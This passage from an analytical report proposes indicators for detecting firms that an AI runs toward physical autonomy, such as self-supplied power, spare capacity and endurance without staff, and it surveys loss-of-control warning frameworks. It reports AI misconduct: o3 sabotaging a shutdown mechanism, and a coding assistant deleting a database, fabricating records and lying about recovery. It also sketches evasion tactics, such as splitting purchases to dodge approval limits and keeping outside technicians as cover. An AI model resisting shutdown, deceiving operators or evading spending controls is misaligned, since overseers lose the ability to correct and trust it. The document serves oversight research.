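Job advertisements are the only source in the table that depends entirely on what a firm chooses to publish. They can reveal what equipment a firm uses, because an employer looking for a turbine mechanic has to describe the turbine. They can also mislead, because a contractor may employ the workers. From late 2024 Duos managed and deployed APR's turbines under a two-year contract, so someone tracking APR's staff would have had to watch Duos too. When a firm stops advertising for mechanics, it may have automated the work, handed it to a contractor or run out of money.

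### What satellites add

A campus that uses hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, even though a company can keep its ownership private. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched a public database of very large data centres in November 2025, starting with 13 American sites. Its researchers combine satellite images with permits and company statements. They use the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw, since nearly all of that power becomes heat that the equipment must remove. Repeated images show when each building is finished.

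The same approach can reveal turbines, fuel tanks, solar panels and substations, including ones missing from government surveys. Free images from European satellites cover most places every few days, but each pixel is ten metres across, so counting turbines on trailers requires sharper commercial images.

Satellite images cannot show who owns the property in them, so they would look the same the day before APR's sale and the day after. They also cannot show a service contract, spare parts stored in a warehouse, or whether the people on the site work for the owner.

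### How Britain differs

If APR had been British and Musk had taken control of it, a reporter could have expected to find the new owner in Companies House, the official register, without waiting for a minor shareholder's accounts. The register names the people and companies that hold more than 25% of a British company's shares or votes, or otherwise have significant influence over it. Companies have to report changes within weeks, and anyone can search the register for free. Ownership is harder to trace through a foreign company, since the register may not name the owners behind it.

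Britain's public records are weaker on mergers. Companies generally don't have to notify the competition authority of a deal, though buyers in some sensitive industries must notify the government on national security grounds. The competition authority publishes the cases it formally investigates, but it might never open one when a firm buys a small supplier it doesn't compete with.

### Buying, building and contracting

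Suppose the operator of the 300-megawatt data centre wants its own gas plant, or at least the output of one. Its three options would show up differently in public records.

| Trace | Buying an existing plant | Building a new one | Signing a long contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | Yes, if the deal is large enough | Usually none | Usually none |
| Registered owner | Changes | The firm or an affiliate, from the start | Stays the same |
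| Permits | Often only a change of name | Several, before and during construction | None, unless the supplier has to build |
| Satellite images | No change | Months or years of construction | No change, unless the supplier has to build |
| Company reports, if listed | A report if the deal is large, otherwise part of a total | Usually part of total investment | A report if the contract is important enough |

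An acquisition changes a plant's legal records but barely affects the records of its physical operations, because the chimneys, the fuel and usually the workers stay the same. The buyer of a power plant usually also needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission if the plant sells wholesale electricity and is worth more than $10 million, and the application is normally public. A plant that supplies only the data centre next door may not need this approval.

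A firm that builds a new plant doesn't have to notify merger authorities, but it needs land, permits, equipment and a large crew, and the work is visible for months. Outsiders are therefore more likely to get early warning when a firm builds its own capacity than when it buys a supplier, although they may find out late that several unfamiliar companies are working on the same project.

Contracts are the hardest to see. A contract to buy a plant's whole output for twenty years changes neither the plant nor who owns it, and if both companies are private, they can usually keep the terms to themselves. But when a listed company signs a large contract, its investors may learn of it before anything physical happens. On 26 October 2026, SpaceX reported that it had signed a commitment two days earlier to lease computing equipment from an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo. According to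 secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease* (2026), SpaceX will pay about $40 billion of principal over leases of roughly five years each, the first of which will start in the first half of 2027, when the chips arrive. It will pay a twentieth of each batch's cost every quarter, or about $2 billion a quarter plus interest once every batch is in place.

The public knew of a $40 billion lease within two days, while the name of APR's buyer, in a deal a fortieth of the size, took four weeks from closing to appear in a newspaper. The lease also shows that a company can control assets without owning them. SpaceX will choose the data centres and use the machines, but the Apollo entity will legally own them, so a search for assets that SpaceX owns would miss them.

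### Who took the decision?

All of these records describe assets, legal owners or people who sign. A person must certify that a merger notification is accurate. Executives sign a listed company's reports, and a "responsible official" certifies the air permit application for larger sources of pollution. British law requires every company to have at least one human director. These rules exist to give the authorities somebody to punish for a false statement, not to reveal how the firm reached its decision.

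Nothing suggests that an AI chose APR. But if an AI had picked the company, negotiated the price and drafted the papers, and Musk had only approved the deal, the FTC would have published the same three names. Duos would have reported the same proceeds, and the turbines would have needed the same permits.

The confidential documents in a merger notification might be an exception, since they can include the analysis executives relied on. An official who read them might notice that an AI had written the case for the purchase. The official still would not know who made the decision, because people who run their own firms also ask AI for such reports. To tell the two kinds of firm apart, the official would need internal records, such as how often the human officers had rejected the AI's proposals.

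The public certificate in Delaware's proposed programme would disclose AI management, but only for companies that applied to join. It also would not show whether the AI or the human owner had wanted to buy a particular power plant.

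## Which indicators would separate growing autonomy from ordinary expansion?

Public records can show that a firm has bought a gas plant, but ordinary firms buy gas plants too. The strength of any indicator as evidence depends on how much more common it is at firms seeking autonomy than at other firms.

### How much one sign proves

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 firms, or 1%, are seeking autonomy, and that 80% of those 100 generate most of their own electricity, compared with 20% of the other 9,900. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. A list of every firm that generates most of its own electricity would include 80 that are seeking autonomy and 1,980 that are not, so about 4% of the listed firms (80 of 2,060) would be seeking autonomy.

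More indicators help if they are independent, meaning that an ordinary firm that shows one is no more likely than other ordinary firms to show the next, and likewise for firms seeking autonomy. If each indicator appears in 80% of firms seeking autonomy and 20% of ordinary firms, then under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each sighting multiplies the odds that a firm is seeking autonomy by 80/20, or 4.

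| Independent sightings | Odds that the firm is seeking autonomy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 to 99 | 39% |

Even after three sightings, the firm is probably not seeking autonomy, but this conclusion depends heavily on how common such firms are assumed to be. Three sightings raise the probability to 6% if one firm in 1,000 is seeking autonomy, and to 88% if one in ten is.

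The starting figure should depend partly on technology, because no firm can become very autonomous without robots that can do repairs. Cotra and Lee both chose robots when asked what they would watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how fast factories are making humanoids. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks that if robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, people probably still have an essential role.

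The 39% figure assumes that the observer looked for three indicators and found all three. If the observer looked for eight and found three, the five missing ones outweigh the three found, so the firm is less likely to be seeking autonomy than it seemed at the start. About one in five ordinary firms would show at least three of eight independent indicators by chance.

### Signs that share a cause

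A power shortage could lead an ordinary firm to generate its own electricity, stockpile fuel and pay high prices for generators. Seeing all three would then be much weaker evidence of growing autonomy than the table suggests.

Suppose that 20% of ordinary firms are in places short of power, and that each of the three signs appears at 80% of those firms and at 5% of ordinary firms elsewhere. Each sign still appears at 20% of ordinary firms overall, but about 1,015 of the 9,900 ordinary firms now show all three, instead of 79. If the signs are independent among the 100 firms seeking autonomy, about 51 of those firms also show all three. The probability that a firm showing all three is seeking autonomy is then about 5%, so the second and third signs have added almost nothing to the first.

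An observer who knows where power is short can judge these signs more accurately. In those places, a sign is not evidence of growing autonomy, because ordinary firms show it as often as firms that are growing more autonomous. Where power is plentiful, only 5% of ordinary firms show a given sign, so seeing one raises the probability of growing autonomy from 1% to 14%. In this example, ruling out a shortage helps as much as finding a second independent sign.

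### Who decides

The following eight indicators are a new proposal, except for a few measures taken from the works named below. Two of the indicators concern who makes a firm's decisions.

| Indicator | Measure | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation | What would rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending without human review | Share of spending, by value, that AI commits and no person reviews | Auditors, banks | The purchases are small and routine | AI also commits the firm to long, expensive contracts |
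| Few people able to overrule the AI | Number of people with the authority and knowledge to block its decisions, and how often they do | Auditors, inspectors | The firm is small, or the AI's proposals are good | Managers approve bad proposals that auditors planted as a test |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposed tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) described how AI companies could measure something similar in their own research. After each major decision, a company would ask its staff whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The company would also keep a list of what its AI systems may do and which actions need a person's approval. Both the survey and the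 list would work for purchases of power plants.

A list of what a firm's AI agents may do should be fairly easy to produce, since any firm that uses them has to decide this. But Chan and colleagues warn that human approval can be a formality, and that staff may play down the AI's role. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggests another way to look past formal approval, which is to count the changes to a company's code that AI both wrote and reviewed. The equivalent for spending is to count the purchases that one AI proposes and another approves, which a firm might otherwise report as reviewed.

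Chan and colleagues also describe a test in which researchers tell an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether the company's safeguards catch it. Auditors could adapt this by adding 20 proposals for overpriced equipment to those a manager is asked to approve over a year. A manager who blocks 18 of them is reviewing the AI's work, but one who blocks only one is probably approving proposals without checking them.

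These two indicators can show that AI runs a firm, but not whether the firm is independent. A shop whose AI manager spends freely may still depend on outsiders for everything it sells.

### Control of inputs

| Indicator | Measure | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation | What would rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal supply | Share of the power, repairs and robots it uses that the firm provides itself | Grid operators, equipment makers, inspectors | Outside suppliers are slow or expensive | The firm keeps its own supply after cheaper, equally reliable suppliers appear |
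| Spare capacity | Capacity beyond peak use, normal backup and planned growth | Permit offices, insurers, lenders | The firm expects to grow faster, or to sell the surplus | The growth never comes and the firm turns buyers away |
| Premium for control | Extra cost of owning compared with the cheapest equally reliable contract | Auditors, lenders, rejected suppliers | A bad forecast, or concern for reputation | The firm overpays repeatedly, but only for things its machines need |

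It is hard to decide how much spare capacity is normal. Pandey and co-authors estimate that an off-grid site using 200 megawatts may need 286 megawatts of engines. At the same ratio, the 300-megawatt data centre would need about 430. If its owner installed 600, about 170 megawatts would need another explanation. That extra capacity would cost $340 million at the $2 million per megawatt that Anthropic paid for its generators. An order for more chips or a permit for a second building would explain the surplus well. The surplus would be harder to explain if the site still used 300 megawatts three years later and the owner had refused to sell the spare capacity.

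*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five things an AI system needs to operate at a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. The paper treats all five as things people could cut off to stop an AI that was out of control. An observer could use the same list to check which inputs people outside the firm can still withhold.

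Ownership is a particularly poor guide to who controls robots. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. Observers should therefore record both who owns a robot and who can update its software.

### Falling dependence

| Indicator | Measure | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation | What would rule that out |
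|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total human labour content | Human hours per unit of output, including hours at suppliers | Statistical agencies, auditors with access to suppliers | Machines have become cheaper than people | The firm automates jobs that people would do more cheaply |
| Endurance | Days the firm could run without deliveries, with and without its staff | Insurers, inspectors | It is preparing for storms or strikes, or customers demand it | Its stocks far exceed what customers or insurers ask for |
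| Loss of outside technicians' access | Visits and remote logins by outside technicians, per machine | Equipment makers, service companies | The firm has hired its own technicians | Nobody has replaced them, yet the machines still get repaired |

These three indicators track physical autonomy, whatever the firm's motive. A firm that automated its repairs only to save wages would depend on people as little, and be as hard to refuse, as one that had planned to become independent. *understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a post on LessWrong, points out that an AI that harmed the people who maintain its machines would undermine its own survival. Once it no longer needed them, it would lose that reason for restraint.

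Labour content is the hardest of the three to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler figure for AI research, the share of spending that goes on computing. Companies could calculate it from their accounts, but it can mislead. If a company spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else, the share is 60%. If the price of computing then rises by half, the share rises to 69%, although no machine has replaced anyone. In a footnote, Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure by Trammell, the "network-adjusted capital share", which would show how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

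An average can also hide the most important change. Chan and colleagues note that AI might do nearly all of a company's research while the work still had to wait for one human task. Automating that last task would barely change the figures but could greatly speed up the research. A firm might also cut its labour content by 98% and still need a few people every day to replace failed parts. To detect this dependence, observers should look at both labour content and the number of days the firm could run without its staff.

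When Unipro lost access to General Electric's technicians, it replaced them with its own specialists, so it was no less dependent on people than before. If a firm lost the same access but employed fewer technicians every year while its turbines kept passing inspection, that would suggest growing autonomy.

Automation can also cause several indicators to appear together. A firm that uses AI everywhere to cut costs might let it spend without review, need fewer human hours and stop calling outside technicians, all in the same year. But a cost-cutting firm would not knowingly overpay for control of something it could easily buy. A power shortage might explain a high price for generators, but not how they get repaired without people. The most convincing combination of indicators is therefore that a firm repeatedly overpays for control of plentiful inputs and maintains its machines without human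 technicians, because no common business reason explains both.

### Two existing approaches to warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of warning signs for AI models in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, analysts listed what an enemy would do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for it. The paper defines an "indicator" as a behaviour that could precede a loss of control, and an "indication" as a documented case of that behaviour.

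The institute's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrong goal learned in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Only the acquisition of resources resembles backward integration, and the framework's signs of it are digital traces such as strange network connections, requests for extra permissions and copied data. If an AI manager bought a power plant and the firm's owner signed for it, the purchase would be authorised, so this indicator would not apply.

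The eight indicators for firms have the opposite weakness, because they would not detect an AI that lied to its operators while its firm still bought everything from outsiders. The institute can also draw on much better evidence, because researchers can test a model many times. In one experiment it cites, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Researchers cannot run repeated trials on a data-centre company to measure how often it would build power plants it doesn't need.

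The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At Level 3, incidents recur in ordinary use, or two or more indicators appear together. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level applies today.

Counting indicators this way can mislead, because several may have the same cause. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage, and falsely said nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this incident and a similar earlier test. They also report that the assistant's objective prioritised finishing tasks and minimising errors, without enough limits on how it could do so. That one flaw could have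 produced all three behaviours.

The framework's distinction between Levels 3 and 4 would also work well for firms. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the main difference is whether people can still reverse what has happened. For a firm, the test would be whether its owner could still sell the power plant, bring back the outside technicians or replace the AI without stopping the business.

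In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no agreement on the best warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently when tested. They recommend that governments improve information sharing, including by tracking computing resources.

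They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Records of power, robots and repairs could help with detection because they don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. In the scenario for a RAND crisis exercise, AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Ideally, indicators of physical autonomy would alert people well before that point.

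### Companies run by people already show the signs

xAI is building its own power plant, Amazon owns its robot maker, and Anthropic paid a price for generators at the top of the usual range. People run all three companies. If signs like these appear at 60% of ordinary AI companies, instead of 20%, one sighting raises the probability of autonomy-seeking from 1% to only 1.3%. Three independent sightings raise it to 2.3%.

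This objection is largely right at present for the indicators about inputs. Observers can partly answer it by comparing each company with others of similar size that face the same shortage. They will learn more once power is easier to get and they can see which companies keep expensive plants. Until then, knowing who makes the decisions and who does the repairs is more informative than knowing who owns the generators.

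Some companies run by people may also want independence, for example from a regulator or an unreliable supplier, and the indicators would pick them up too. The indicators can show that a company is becoming more physically autonomous without showing that AI runs it, so observers also need to know who made the decisions.

### Firms would adapt to the measures

An AI that needs approval for any purchase above $10 million could buy a $200 million plant without approval by splitting the purchase into 25 orders of $8 million each. It could also keep inviting outside technicians while its own robots did the real work. Chan and colleagues expect that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations check the figures or collect the data themselves.

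Purchases and fuel stocks are much harder to fake than human review. Auditors can add up all the orders for one project, and an equipment maker has its own record of the parts it sold. A firm that wants inspectors to find only three days of fuel has to keep the rest somewhere else, where it may be useless in an emergency, so hiding fuel could make the firm more dependent on outside supplies. But a firm can fake human review by paying someone to click "approve", so auditors would have to test it without warning.

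Firms can also adapt by waiting to buy until the next shortage. Indicators based on purchases would then reveal little until the shortage ended.

### Disclosure costs money and reveals secrets

Chan and colleagues think information about AI's role in major decisions would be highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. A detailed list of what AI may do without approval could also show attackers where the company's defences are weak. A data centre's endurance is sensitive too, because a supplier that knows the centre has nine days of fuel knows how long to hold out in a dispute.

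Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for companies to report such figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra is sceptical of both ideas. She argues that there are so few leading AI companies that people could guess which one was behind an anonymous figure, and that a small government agency might lack the expertise to interpret the data quickly or the credibility to sound an alarm. She compares confidential reporting to a pandemic in which only governments could see infection data. Her argument is strongest for new indicators like these, because outside researchers would need data to find out which ones work.

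The cost of inspections depends on how many firms inspectors visit. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million and always reveals whether a firm is seeking autonomy. In the example of 10,000 firms with independent indicators, inspecting every firm that shows a particular sign would cost about $2.1 billion and find 80 of the 100 firms seeking autonomy, or $26 million for each one found. Inspecting only firms that show three particular signs would cost about $130 million, or $2.5 million for each one found, but it would find only 51 and miss the other 49. Regulators could reduce the cost further by covering only sites that use more than, say, 100 megawatts, since few businesses have sites that large.

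Regulators would still have to decide how high a figure can go before they act. Anthropic has published figures on the role of AI in its development work and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits. Thresholds for these indicators should trigger an inspection rather than a penalty, because even three independent sightings would be wrong more often than right in the example.

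### What insiders and business partners can see

Several groups can already see things that the public cannot, though none of them is looking for physical autonomy.

| Who | What they can see | Why they might miss growing autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Financial auditors | Contracts, payment approvals and deals with affiliates | They check whether the accounts are accurate, not why the firm wanted a plant |
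| Insurers | Stocks of fuel and parts, and the likely length of an interruption | A rich firm can do without insurance |
| Lenders | Forecasts, supply contracts and engineers' reports | A firm can pay cash |
| Safety inspectors | The machines on a site and the people working there | Their powers usually cover only safety |
| Equipment makers | Repairs, orders for parts and sometimes data from the machines | The firm can end its service contract |
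| Employees | Whether managers really review the AI's decisions | They may fear dismissal |

Insurers, lenders and equipment makers get this information because the firm wants something from them. A firm that needs less from outsiders can therefore avoid being watched by them. If it paid off its loans, cancelled its insurance and ended its service contracts within a year or two, it might only be rich and cautious, but the outsiders who knew most about its machines would no longer see them. The public would then have to rely more on auditors and inspectors with a legal right of access.

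Employees may be the only people who know about problems that stay inside the firm. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on this point. Companies are under more pressure to disclose AI incidents that harm outsiders than incidents confined to their own systems. If an AI manager evaded a spending limit and the firm quietly cancelled the order, the public might never hear of it. Somani and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees of AI developers to report such incidents. Firms that use AI managers but don't develop them would need these channels too.

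### Which new disclosures would add most?

Public records are weakest on who made a decision and how long a firm could run alone, so a new disclosure on each would probably add the most.

One indicator would be a public statement of how the firm approved its large physical purchases. For any power plant, robot maker or factory that cost more than, say, $50 million, the firm would state whether AI had chosen it, who could have refused the purchase, and how many of the AI's proposals those people had refused that year. Auditors would check a sample of these decisions. They could also see the best offer the firm had turned down, which the public could not, and use it to calculate how much extra the firm had paid for control.

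The other would be an endurance statement. An independent engineer would calculate how many days the firm's largest sites could run without deliveries, first with staff at work and then without staff or outside technicians. To protect itself in disputes with suppliers, the firm could publish only a range, such as "under a week" or "one to six months", and give regulators the exact figures. The gap between the two figures would show how much a site still depended on people. If the second figure rose from three days to 180, the site would hardly need them for half a year.

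The two statements would measure different things, and outside checks would rule out many innocent explanations. Suppose that with these checks, each warning sign appeared at 5% of ordinary firms and still at 80% of firms seeking autonomy. If the signs were independent, seeing both would raise the probability that a firm was seeking autonomy from 1% to 72%. Without the checks, at the earlier rate of 20% for ordinary firms, it would rise to only 14%.

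If regulators could require only one of the two, the endurance statement would be the better choice. An engineer can visit the site to check fuel, spare parts and repair robots, whereas an approval can look the same whether or not anybody thought about it. The statement would also reveal a firm that had become independent without any human or AI intending it.
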